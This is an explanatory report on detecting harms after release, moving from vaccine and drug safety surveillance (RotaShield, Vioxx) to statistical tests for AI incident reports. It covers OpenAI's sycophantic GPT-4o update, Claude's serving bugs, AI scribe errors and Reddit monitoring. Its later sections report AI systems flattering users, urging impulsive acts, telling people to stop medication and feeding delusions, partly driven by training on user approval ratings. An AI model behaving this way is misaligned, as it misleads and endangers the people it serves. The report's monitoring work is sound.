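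The CDC was worried anyway, partly because it knew that VAERS misses many cases. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) later compared VAERS with two other sources and estimated that VAERS had received 47% of the cases. This figure overstates how much the CDC knew in time. The three sources together contained 84 cases, so 47% means at least about 40 reports, and only 15 had arrived by early July. Most of the others probably came after the CDC had made the danger public.

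The timing of the illnesses was more revealing. Twelve of the 15 babies became ill within a week of a dose, all between the third and seventh days. Doctors are quicker to suspect a vaccine when an illness follows soon afterwards, so some clustering in the first week was likely even if the vaccine was harmless. But in that case, some of the illnesses should have begun on the first two days. VAERS had also received only four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*.

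The CDC then looked for evidence that didn't depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. Researchers searched hospital records at Kaiser Permanente, a health care company, in northern California. In the week after a dose, the rate of intussusception was equivalent to 314 cases per 100,000 babies a year, compared with 45 among babies who had never had the vaccine. But only three vaccinated babies there had developed the condition in total. After adjusting for age, the researchers estimated that the risk in that week was 5.7 times the normal level, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 50, so chance could still explain the difference. Minnesota's records gave a similar rate of 292.

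On 16 July 1999 the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine until it knew more. The virus's season was still months away in most of the country, so waiting carried little risk. Larger studies then found that vaccinated babies were 30 to 37 times as likely as others to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Only about one dose in 10,000 caused the injury, but the CDC thinks VAERS could detect it because it was unusual and came soon after the dose. The agency expects harms that develop slowly to be much harder to detect.

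### A drug injury that looked like ordinary illness

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999, caused heart attacks. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*). The withdrawal followed a trial in which patients on Vioxx began to have more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo after 18 months of treatment.

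Reports had given little warning about Vioxx. Pink Sheet's *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004) quotes Steven Galson, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, as saying it is "almost impossible" to separate heart disease caused by a drug from the millions of other cases each year. Merck's head of research said reports from around the world had shown nothing of concern.

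Suppose a million older patients take a painkiller for a year, and 10,000 of them would have had a heart attack anyway. If the drug raises the risk by half, 15,000 would have one. The drug would have injured 5,000 people, far more than RotaShield did. But a heart attack in an older patient needs no special explanation, and a doctor treating one can't tell whether the drug caused it.

David Graham, an FDA scientist who had studied Vioxx, told the US Senate that he had feared this combination of a widely used drug and a common illness. He applied the risks from Merck's own trials to the American population and estimated between 88,000 and 139,000 extra cases (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). His colleague Sandra Kweder told the same hearing that studies of patients outside trials were hard to interpret because smoking, diabetes and high blood pressure also cause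 heart attacks (*Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, 2004).

Medical records could have revealed the danger of Vioxx years before drug reports did. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) compared the World Health Organization's collection of drug reports with European databases covering about 30 million patients. In the patient databases, people taking Vioxx were having heart attacks at 4.5 times the rate of others by the third quarter of 2000. The reports did not cross the usual threshold for a warning until the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93% had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the publicity.

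The researchers knew what to look for, and their method did not correct for other differences between patients. Moslemzadeh and colleagues addressed these differences by comparing British patients with themselves. For each patient who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, they checked whether Vioxx use was more likely in the three months before the event than in earlier periods. Lifelong traits such as sex cancel out in this comparison. It would have revealed the danger within two years of the drug's launch, while a comparison between different patients would have taken three. Over the whole period, however, the estimated increase in risk was 83% when patients were compared with themselves and 18% when they were compared with each other, so the records were more useful for detecting the problem than for measuring it.

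The reports may have contained more evidence than this history suggests. In *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way*, Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues (2017) found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the FDA's reports on Vioxx from 1999 onwards. But the researchers sorted at least some reports by the date of the illness, so a heart attack in 2000 that a lawyer reported in 2005 might appear under 2000. Lawyers' reports increased substantially after a trial published in November 2000 linked the drug to heart attacks. At the time, Merck claimed the result arose because the other drug in the trial protected the heart.

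Most of the harms that people fear from chatbots, such as depression, loneliness and bad decisions, resemble heart attacks more than a blocked bowel in a baby because they are common and have many possible causes. In the Vioxx case, patient records compensated for weak reports because they listed both the prescription and the heart attack, even if nobody had connected them. With a chatbot, the developer has the record of use, a hospital or employer may have a record of what happened to the user, and hardly anyone can link the two.

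### Comparing reports with other reports

An office that doesn't know a system's exposure can compare its reports with those about other systems. The proportional reporting ratio, a standard tool in drug safety, is the share of one product's reports that mention a particular harm, divided by the share of all other products' reports that mention it. Here is an invented example for a new version of a chatbot:

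| | Reports mentioning delusions | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All other versions | 60 | 5,940 | 6,000 |

Delusions appear in 40 of 800 reports on the new version (5%) and in 60 of 6,000 reports on the older versions (1%), a ratio of 5. Because the older versions have more reports of delusions in total, an analyst who looked only at the raw counts would have investigated the wrong versions.

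A high ratio can be a fluke when it rests on few reports. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses a typical rule, which requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 with a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the version made no difference. In this example, chi-squared is about 78 and the confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 7.4, so the result easily qualifies as a warning signal, a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation but not proof of cause.

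The ratio measures the mix of complaints, so it can change even when the rate of harm doesn't. If the new version also had a billing fault that brought in another 3,200 complaints, the same 40 reports of delusions would be 1% of 4,000, and the ratio would fall from 5 to 1. Fixing the fault would raise it back to 5, although users' risk of delusions had stayed the same.

Records that list one product under many names also distort the ratio. Maciejewski and colleagues found 378 names for the antidepressant fluoxetine in the FDA's data. When they searched only for Prozac, its best-known name, they found four reports of sexual dysfunction, a well-known side effect, and a similar ratio was an unremarkable 1.75. When they combined all the names, they found 87 reports and the ratio rose to 6.67. Dozens of apps with different names can likewise run on one AI model, and an office that treats each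 app as a separate product may never collect enough reports on any of them.

In about 5% of the FDA's reports, the side effect listed was the illness the drug was meant to treat, such as diabetes in patients taking a diabetes drug. Similarly, chatbots that people use for company will attract reports of loneliness from people who were already lonely. Before treating those reports as a warning, an analyst would need to know whether each person was lonely before using the chatbot.

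### Comparing a group's reports with its share of users

A system may be safe for most people and harmful to one group. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, the 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues that defined the report-to-incidence ratio, presents a way to find such groups from reports about a single system. A group can be any set of users that the office can identify. It could be demographic, such as women over 60, but it could also be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine or everyone who writes to a chatbot in Polish.

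The method flags a group when its share of the reports is more than β (beta) times its share of the users, where β is a chosen factor. If β is 1.75 and the group makes up 20% of users, the office looks for evidence that the group sends more than 35% of the reports.

Some groups complain more readily than others, so a group can send more reports without suffering more harm. The method therefore assumes that the group's number of reports per case of harm (its report-to-incidence ratio) is at most *b* times the ratio among all users.

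The rest follows from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of being in a group given a report to the probability of a report given membership of the group:

P(group | report) = P(report | group) × P(group) ÷ P(report)

Dividing both sides by P(group) gives

P(report | group) ÷ P(report) = P(group | report) ÷ P(group)

The right-hand side is the group's share of reports divided by its share of users, which is at least β for a correctly flagged group. Its members are therefore at least β times as likely to report as the average user. By definition, the probability of harm is the probability of a report divided by the report-to-incidence ratio. This holds both for the group and for all users, so

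relative risk = P(harm | group) ÷ P(harm) = [P(report | group) ÷ P(report)] × [ratio for all users ÷ ratio for the group]

The first bracket is at least β and the second is at least 1/*b*, so the relative risk is at least β/*b*. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4, so members of the group suffer the harm at least 40% more often than the average user, even if they report 25% more readily.

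The office does not need to know what fraction of harms people report. If every group reported only one harm in a thousand, the shares and the conclusion would stay the same, although the office would have to wait longer for enough reports.

Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate the absolute rate of harm in a group, which requires stronger assumptions. Suppose β is 1.5, unharmed members of the group report by mistake as often as the average user reports for any reason, and harmed members report twice as often. If a fraction *h* of the group has been harmed, its reporting rate is 2*h* + (1 − *h*) times the average. This reaches 1.5 only if *h* is at least one half, so an office that knew how often people report correctly and by mistake could tell that at least half of a group reporting at that rate had been harmed.

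### Watching the reports as they arrive

To raise the alarm as soon as it has enough evidence, an office will want to check the data after every report. Ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for this. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance each time someone runs it, so an analyst who keeps checking will eventually get a false alarm by chance.

Dai and colleagues avoid the problem with a test that works like a series of bets. For each group, the office starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that each new report will come from that group. The test sets the odds so that the office can't expect to make money unless the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users. If the money grows to a very large amount, either the office has been extraordinarily lucky or the group is over-represented.

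Take an invented group that makes up 10% of users, with β set to 2, so the dividing line is 20% of reports. After each report, the office multiplies the pot by

1 + bet size × (1 − 0.2) if the report comes from the group, or
1 + bet size × (0 − 0.2) if it does not.

With a bet size of 1, each report from the group multiplies the pot by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair.

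In a game like this one, where the player can't expect to gain, the chance that the pot ever reaches *K* times its starting value is at most 1/*K*, however long the game goes on. This theorem, called Ville's inequality, lets the office check after every report.

Suppose the office watches 29 groups and accepts a 10% chance of at least one false alarm among them. It divides the 10% equally, so each group has a 0.1/29, or 1 in 290, chance of a false alarm, and its alarm sounds when its pot reaches 290.

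If half the reports come from the group, the pot grows on average by a factor of √(1.8 × 0.8) = 1.2 per report. The pot then reaches 290 after about 31 reports, since 1.2³¹ is about 285. Watching twice as many groups would raise the threshold to 580, which would take only about four more reports to reach.

A fixed bet of 1 works badly when the group is only slightly over-represented. If the group sends 25% of the reports, it is above the dividing line, but the pot will usually shrink because the losses from the other 75% outweigh the gains. With a bet of about 0.3, the pot would grow slowly and reach 290 after roughly 770 reports. The real test therefore starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it after every report based on how earlier bets turned out. Finding the right bet takes some reports, so the test would usually need somewhat more than 31 in the first example.

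### Myocarditis and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the method on harms that other researchers had already established. The first was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that COVID-19 vaccines cause in rare cases, mainly in young men. They went through the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis in order of arrival and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They set β to 2, assuming that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of reporting. Under that assumption, any group that reports at more than twice the average rate must include some real cases.

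The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Raising β to 3 delayed the first alarm only until 5 April, after 80 reports, so the over-representation was too large for the exact value of β to matter much. Dai and colleagues suggest that the test might have found the pattern with less data than researchers used. That is plausible, but the timing of an alarm also depends on the order in which reports arrive. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports 100 times, the test raised an alarm within 100 reports in only about 80 of the trials.

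The second experiment is closer to AI because it concerns mortgage decisions, which lenders often leave to software. Journalists had found racial disparities in American mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 refused applications from three large lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income.

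No reporting channel existed for these refusals, so the researchers simulated one. In the first version, the applicants with the healthiest finances were the most likely to report, at 90%, compared with 10% for those with the worst. In the second, every refused applicant reported. In the third, the applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to report, which meant that many reports were about reasonable refusals. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm.

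| β | Healthiest finances report most | Everyone refused reports | Worst finances report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The groups were smaller than in the vaccine experiment and the differences between them were less extreme, so the test needed far more reports. A small increase in β could more than double the wait. In one of the 100 trials that produced the figure of 16,425, the test had not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which the mathematics permits.

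The alarms mostly pointed to groups with a real problem. On average, the first group the betting test flagged had between 1.65 and 1.98 times the typical rate of unjustified refusals, even when the worst-qualified applicants reported most. A quicker test, whose guarantee holds only approximately, was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and the worst-qualified applicants reporting most, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the typical rate. An office that used it might have accused a lender of discriminating against people the lender had treated much like everyone else.

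The simulated applicants were also unusually willing to complain. If a random 6% of refused applicants reported, about the typical reporting rate for drug reactions, the office would need about 8,650 refusals to collect the 519 reports in the middle column. A national lender might refuse that many applicants in a few weeks or months, but a small one might take years.

The mortgage experiment is encouraging because it revealed discrimination that no applicant could have seen. Each applicant knew only that the lender had refused them, and the pattern emerged when those refusals were added up. Reports can therefore reveal a harm that victims don't recognise, but only if the victims notice and report something connected with it.

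### Where the assumptions break down

The method needs each group's true share of users, and AI companies rarely publish these figures. Even the vaccine experiment relied on estimates, because the government data gave vaccination figures by age and by sex but not for the two combined. Dai and colleagues multiplied one share by the other, which works only if the split between men and women is the same at every age. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are women and half are under 30. Multiplying gives 25% for young women, but if most of the young users are men, the true figure might be 12%. Young women could then be harmed at twice the average rate and send 24% of the reports, and the office would see nothing unusual because that is below their estimated 25% share of users.

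Errors in the other direction cause false alarms. If the office believes that a group makes up 10% of users when it makes up 25%, the group will seem to be sending 2.5 times its share of reports even if its members are no worse off than anyone else. Collecting more reports won't correct this mistake and will make the office more certain of it.

The limit on over-reporting, *b*, is even harder to check, because it can't be determined from reports alone. In the mortgage simulation where the worst-qualified applicants reported most, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. New Yorkers in some neighbourhoods report problems with street trees three times as fast as those in others, so large differences are realistic. If *b* is really 2, a β of 1.75 means only that the group's risk is at least 0.875 times the average, which is not evidence of extra harm.

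The method can also miss harm to groups that complain less than average. Suppose recent immigrants suffer a harm twice as often as the average user but are half as likely to report each case. Their share of reports will equal their share of users, so the method will not flag them. An alarm can be good evidence of unequal harm, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a group that seldom reports is harmed no more than others.

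Publicity can quickly change what people report. By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of intussusception in babies who had fallen ill before mid-August, compared with 15 in early July. In that case, the publicity brought in real cases that doctors had not reported earlier. But if a newspaper warns that a chatbot harms teenagers, their parents will start to report problems that other users ignore, and the test may flag teenagers because of the article. The same could have happened with myocarditis, since doctors who had read about the first cases in young men were probably more likely to look for it in other young men.

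An office can guard against this by recording both when a harm happened and when the report arrived, then rerunning the test on reports that arrived before the news broke. If the group was already over-represented, the article can't be the explanation. The reports also need to be reasonably independent, because the guarantee against false alarms assumes that each one is fresh evidence. Fifty people copying the same viral post would multiply the pot fifty times. Dai and colleagues say other versions of the test can relax this assumption, but the office would still need a realistic model of how reports influence each other.

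Someone has to decide which harm to count before any of these calculations can begin. Dai and colleagues chose myocarditis knowing what later research had found, though they point out that doctors' case studies in early 2021 might have suggested it at the time. The CDC also had a hint about RotaShield from trials before the vaccine went on sale, in which five of 10,054 vaccinated babies developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it led officials to create a search term for the condition in VAERS, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

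The number of reports needed for an alarm grows much more slowly than the number of kinds of harm being watched. If the office in the betting example watched 1,000 kinds of harm in each of its 29 groups, the threshold would rise from 290 to 290,000, and an alarm would take about 69 reports of the harm instead of 31. A harm nobody has thought of is a greater difficulty because it isn't among the 1,000. Reports of it will be scattered under "other" or several familiar headings, and any one heading might not collect enough to raise an alarm. Someone first has to notice that the reports are alike, by reading them or using software that groups similar ones.

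Both methods would miss some harms even with a perfect list. If every version of a chatbot flatters all its users equally, no version or group of users will account for a disproportionate share of the complaints about flattery. Both methods would give a ratio of about 1, however much damage the flattery did. To detect it, an office would have to compare users with people who don't use chatbots, and those people have no reason to send it reports.

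## Reading product feedback and public posts for early signs

If a chatbot suddenly starts flattering users, they may react within hours, long before anyone files a formal report. They click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, type a comment into the product, or post about it online. If the chatbot has always flattered everyone, comparing its versions or groups of users won't reveal it.

| | Ratings | Written feedback | Public posts |
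|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read them | The developer | The developer, and sometimes the organisation that bought the product | Anyone |
| What they record | Whether the user liked an answer | What the user thought was wrong | Whatever the user thought worth sharing |
| Transcript | Usually available | Usually available | Only what the user posts |
| Exposure | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Main weakness | Users may like a harmful answer | Few users write | Striking failures get the most attention |

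Ratings are the easiest feedback to count, but a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the answer was false, rude or too long. Written feedback gives the reason. Public posts are the only one of these sources that a regulator or academic can usually read without the company's help. All three depend on users reacting to something, so finding deception that no user suspects requires searching the transcripts.

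### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model's responses flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

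OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a set of "reward signals" scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model uses memory and newer data.

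Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so their role is likely but unproven.

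OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new version. Finally, some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

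The company had to decide whether a few people's unease should outweigh good test results and satisfied users. It launched the update because users responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Complaints soon spread on social media. Dai and colleagues' proposal for reporting schemes describes posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication or agreed that the Earth was flat. Other users said it had become worse at quantitative tasks. Some posters had deliberately provoked the chatbot, for example by asking for monologues from unpleasant fictional characters, so the number of posts is not a reliable measure of how many people it harmed. But their posts did show that the fault was easy to reproduce.

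OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up, but its accounts don't separate the influence of public posts from that of in-product feedback. Dai and colleagues suspect that the posts mattered because likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough tally of reports. Sycophancy was also unusually well suited to Twitter because it seemed to affect everyone, anyone could demonstrate it in a screenshot, and the results were often funny. A fault that gave bad advice only to people with kidney disease would have had none of these advantages.

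### When people approve of what harms them

The A/B test measured whether users liked the new version, and they apparently did. The mistake was to treat their approval as evidence that the new version was good for them. Approval and benefit can differ widely. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 people each ask a chatbot about a personal plan and rate the answer. Of these plans, 900 are harmless and 100 are serious mistakes. The old version points out the mistakes, while the new one praises every plan.

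| | People | Thumbs-up for old version | Thumbs-up for new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless plan | 900 | 540 | 630 |
| Serious mistake | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 580 | 720 |

Approval rises from 58% to 72%, so the new version easily wins the test. Among the people it harms, approval more than doubles. A person who has just heard that a bad plan is brilliant has good reason to click thumbs-up. Few will go back to change the rating by the time the plan fails.

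Ratings become even less useful as a check once a developer has trained the model on them, because a rise in approval may show only that the training worked. The developer needs a measure that the model has not learned to increase, such as a test for flattery kept out of training.

Thumbs-down ratings remain more useful because, as OpenAI notes, they usually mean that something went wrong. A developer can use them to look for faults, as long as it doesn't treat their absence as a sign of safety.

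In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but may not help with dependence, because someone who has given up friends for a chatbot can remain satisfied with it for months. Asking people what they did after a conversation and how it turned out would be more informative than asking whether they were still happy with the product.

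OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It is easy to overrate the testers in hindsight, because some of them probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI would need to record how often that happens to know how much weight to give their concerns. Even so, a vague objection from someone who knows how the model should behave justified at least a specific test for sycophancy, which OpenAI added to its process after the rollback.

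### The bugs that degraded Claude

Later that year, Anthropic's users correctly noticed that something was wrong with Claude, but the company took weeks to recognise the pattern. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse in August and early September.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. Two more followed in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or introduced obvious errors into code, and the other sometimes stopped the model from considering the most likely next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first fault affected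 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

People began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It began rolling out a fix for the first fault on 4 September and finished the rollout on its own platform by 16 September.

Some invented numbers show why the early complaints were easy to miss. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of normal answers and 10% of faulty ones. If 0.8% of answers are faulty, the overall rate is

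0.008 × 10% + 0.992 × 1% = 1.07%

A rise from 1% to 1.07% could just as easily come from a busy Monday or a batch of new users. If 16% of answers are faulty, the rate rises to 2.44%, which is hard to overlook.

Sorting the ratings by server would help much more than collecting more of them. With a million answers a day, the small fault would add about 720 thumbs-downs to the usual 10,000. Chance alone typically moves that total by only about 100, so the rise would be statistically clear, but staff still couldn't tell which of many ordinary causes was behind it. On these assumptions, misdirected requests would get thumbs-downs at ten times the rate of other requests, so the difference would stand out on the first day if the ratings were sorted by server.

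Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to that day's server change. The complaints also conflicted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

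Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also slowed the investigation by restricting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. A thumbs-down report therefore gave engineers evidence that a complaint on social media did not. User reports also led Anthropic to reverse a change to an older model, Opus 3, after people described problems that matched one of the known faults.

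The two companies' experiences suggest that how soon a fault is corrected depends less on its size than on how evenly it is spread. OpenAI took four days to begin reversing a change that affected everyone. Anthropic took about a month to start correcting a fault that at first affected fewer than 1% of requests, and about six weeks to finish on its own platform, even though the people affected complained to the company about the results.

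### What doctors wrote about an AI scribe

Written feedback can show what kind of mistake a product makes, as *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found. The study examined comments that doctors in a large American hospital system typed into an AI scribe between June 2024 and October 2025. The scribe, made by Abridge, listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes.

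The researchers used software to group the 467 comments by meaning. The first attempt put 148 of them in a leftover category, though many clearly concerned patient safety. The researchers then removed 77 comments from groups unrelated to safety, such as praise and feature requests, and grouped the remaining 390 again, which gave clearer results.

The largest group of comments, 72, concerned medication. Doctors reported misspelt drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for changing a dose gradually. Another 59 described missing or inaccurate accounts of discussions, including talks about the risks of surgery. In 37, the scribe had confused who said what or who was in the room, or recorded a past diagnosis wrongly. The researchers also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Some of these doctors described invented diagnoses and examination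 findings, but others said their scribe reduced mistakes by letting them concentrate on the patient.

The comments are much less useful for estimating how often these errors occur. The product had drafted notes for 50,123 appointments, and doctors commented on only 0.93% of them. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented and one wrote 151 comments, nearly a third of the total. The second-largest group of comments, 67 about sleep medicine, seems to come mostly from a single specialist. Doctors in other fields may have corrected just as many errors without commenting, so these comments don't show that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine.

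An audit of similar products suggests that the comments leave out many errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. They used AI models to look for errors and then to challenge each suspected one. At least one error withstood the challenge in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

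If the hospital's scribe failed at the same rate, about 15,700 of its notes contained an error, or roughly 40 such notes for every safety-related comment. This estimate is rough. The audit did not name its three products and gave them no patient records. Hospitals often supply these records, which would have prevented some of the errors. The rate falls to 24.8% if we exclude the invented names and dates that records might have prevented. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. In a sample of the notes, Fox and colleagues could get any figure from 28% to 97% by changing the standard of proof. Doctors also have no reason to comment on errors they consider trivial.

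Doctors are unusually well placed to spot these mistakes because they were at the appointment and must sign the note. If even they comment on so few, a company that hears little from ordinary users should not assume its product is working well.

### Watching r/ChatGPT for three years

Unlike comments inside ChatGPT, posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT are public. For *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025, excluding very short posts and those with fewer than two comments. They then designed a monitoring method, PuLSE, and tested whether it could have spotted a change in how people used ChatGPT while the change was happening.

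PuLSE works in six steps:

1. A language model turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. A second program, called a sparse autoencoder, learns a fixed set of topics from the first posts. It tries to rebuild each post's numbers from just a few topics, and it improves the topics until the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.
3. Another language model reads examples of each topic and gives it a name, such as "login problems".
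4. As new posts arrive, PuLSE checks whether the topics still describe them well. If the average error is more than 5% above its original level, PuLSE raises an alarm and learns a new set of topics from all the posts so far.
5. People choose which topics to watch.
6. For each of these, PuLSE tests whether the topic's share of new posts has risen more than 5% above its past average, using the same kind of betting test that Dai's team had applied to vaccine and mortgage reports.

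PuLSE started with 64 topics learned from the first 16 weeks of posts and had to relearn them only three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. After the second update, one topic was emotional reliance on AI "as therapist or confidant". The date of this topic's alarm depends on how many topics an office watches at once. The table gives results for tests that began in April 2024.

| Topics watched | Alarm about emotional reliance |
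|---|---|
| 1 | 20 October 2024 |
| 3 | 29 October 2024 |
| 10 | 14 November 2024 |
| 64 | 17 December 2024 |

Watching more topics delays the alarm because PuLSE, like the earlier betting test, divides a fixed 10% risk of a false alarm among everything it watches. PuLSE also tests a topic only on posts that arrive after someone has decided to watch it. If staff notice a surge in posts about therapy, they can start a test that day, but the surge becomes part of the past average and doesn't count as evidence of growth. For alarms about the quality of the topics, a separate limit keeps the expected share of unnecessary alarms to 10%.

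The researchers knew in advance that emotional reliance would matter, but an office that lacked this knowledge and watched all 64 topics would still have had its alarm four months before the sycophantic update. Its staff would have had to recognise which alarm was important, though, because other topics also grew over the three years, including complaints about memory and lost conversations. One of the earliest alarms would have been for posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT, and Dai and colleagues doubt that anyone at the time would have thought gratitude worth watching.

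The choice of topics mattered more than their number. When the researchers ran the tests with topics learned in early 2023, PuLSE never raised an alarm about therapy, even though one of the topics was therapy. That topic probably fitted the later posts too poorly. An office could therefore run a statistically sound test for two years and miss the change because its categories were out of date.

An alarm in October 2024 would not have completely surprised OpenAI, which had mentioned the risk of emotional reliance in a safety document on GPT-4o that August. The posts would have added evidence that use for emotional support and companionship was growing. Over the whole period, the researchers found that posts about emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April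 2025.

### What the posts cannot show

The growth appeared to begin with the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but this doesn't prove that GPT-4o caused it. The researchers looked for turning points at only 12 dates, all of them major OpenAI releases. If people had begun to use ChatGPT differently in June for some unrelated reason, the method would probably still have dated the change to a nearby release. OpenAI had also introduced memory in April, which may have made the chatbot feel more like a companion. Dai and colleagues therefore make no formal claim about cause.

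The posts also cannot show how common emotional use was. People post about what seems new or moves them strongly, and they stop mentioning what has become routine. Posts about programming fell sharply over the three years, though people surely kept using ChatGPT to write code. Reddit's users are also younger, more educated and more often male and white than the general population. A study by OpenAI's economics team put companionship and social or emotional issues at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, but a share of messages can't be compared directly with a share of posts. To measure prevalence, outsiders need actual conversations, which they can sometimes get from volunteers.

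PuLSE's limit on false alarms covers only alarms caused by chance. As with formal reports, publicity could increase the share of posts about AI therapy without any change in how people used ChatGPT.

More importantly, growth in emotional use doesn't necessarily mean growth in harm. Many of the posts were enthusiastic. Of those about therapy but not companionship, 20% included a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Some of these people may have benefited, and others may have been like the users who gave the sycophantic update a thumbs-up. Nobody could tell from the posts who was in which group.

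Complaint counts can even suggest that the wrong model is more harmful. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. Researchers counted 1,332 posts over the following week that complained about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 of them, about 30%, involved emotional engagement. The posts might be more accurately read as evidence of how much some people had come to depend on GPT-4o, but an office that only counted complaints would have concluded that GPT-5 was the more harmful model.

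### Delusions and crises

Some users have had much worse experiences than dependence, coming to believe that a chatbot was conscious, that it had chosen them for a mission, or that someone was trying to kill them. Very few of these cases reach an official body. Gizmodo asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, for a year's complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. Many had nothing to do with mental health, such as those about subscriptions people couldn't cancel, fake ChatGPT websites, and bad advice on feeding a puppy. One complaint, which Gizmodo described in a separate article, came from a user in their sixties whom ChatGPT had led to believe that they were the target of an assassination plot. Another news site's records request, reported in FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, turned up about 200 complaints against major AI companies,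 including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

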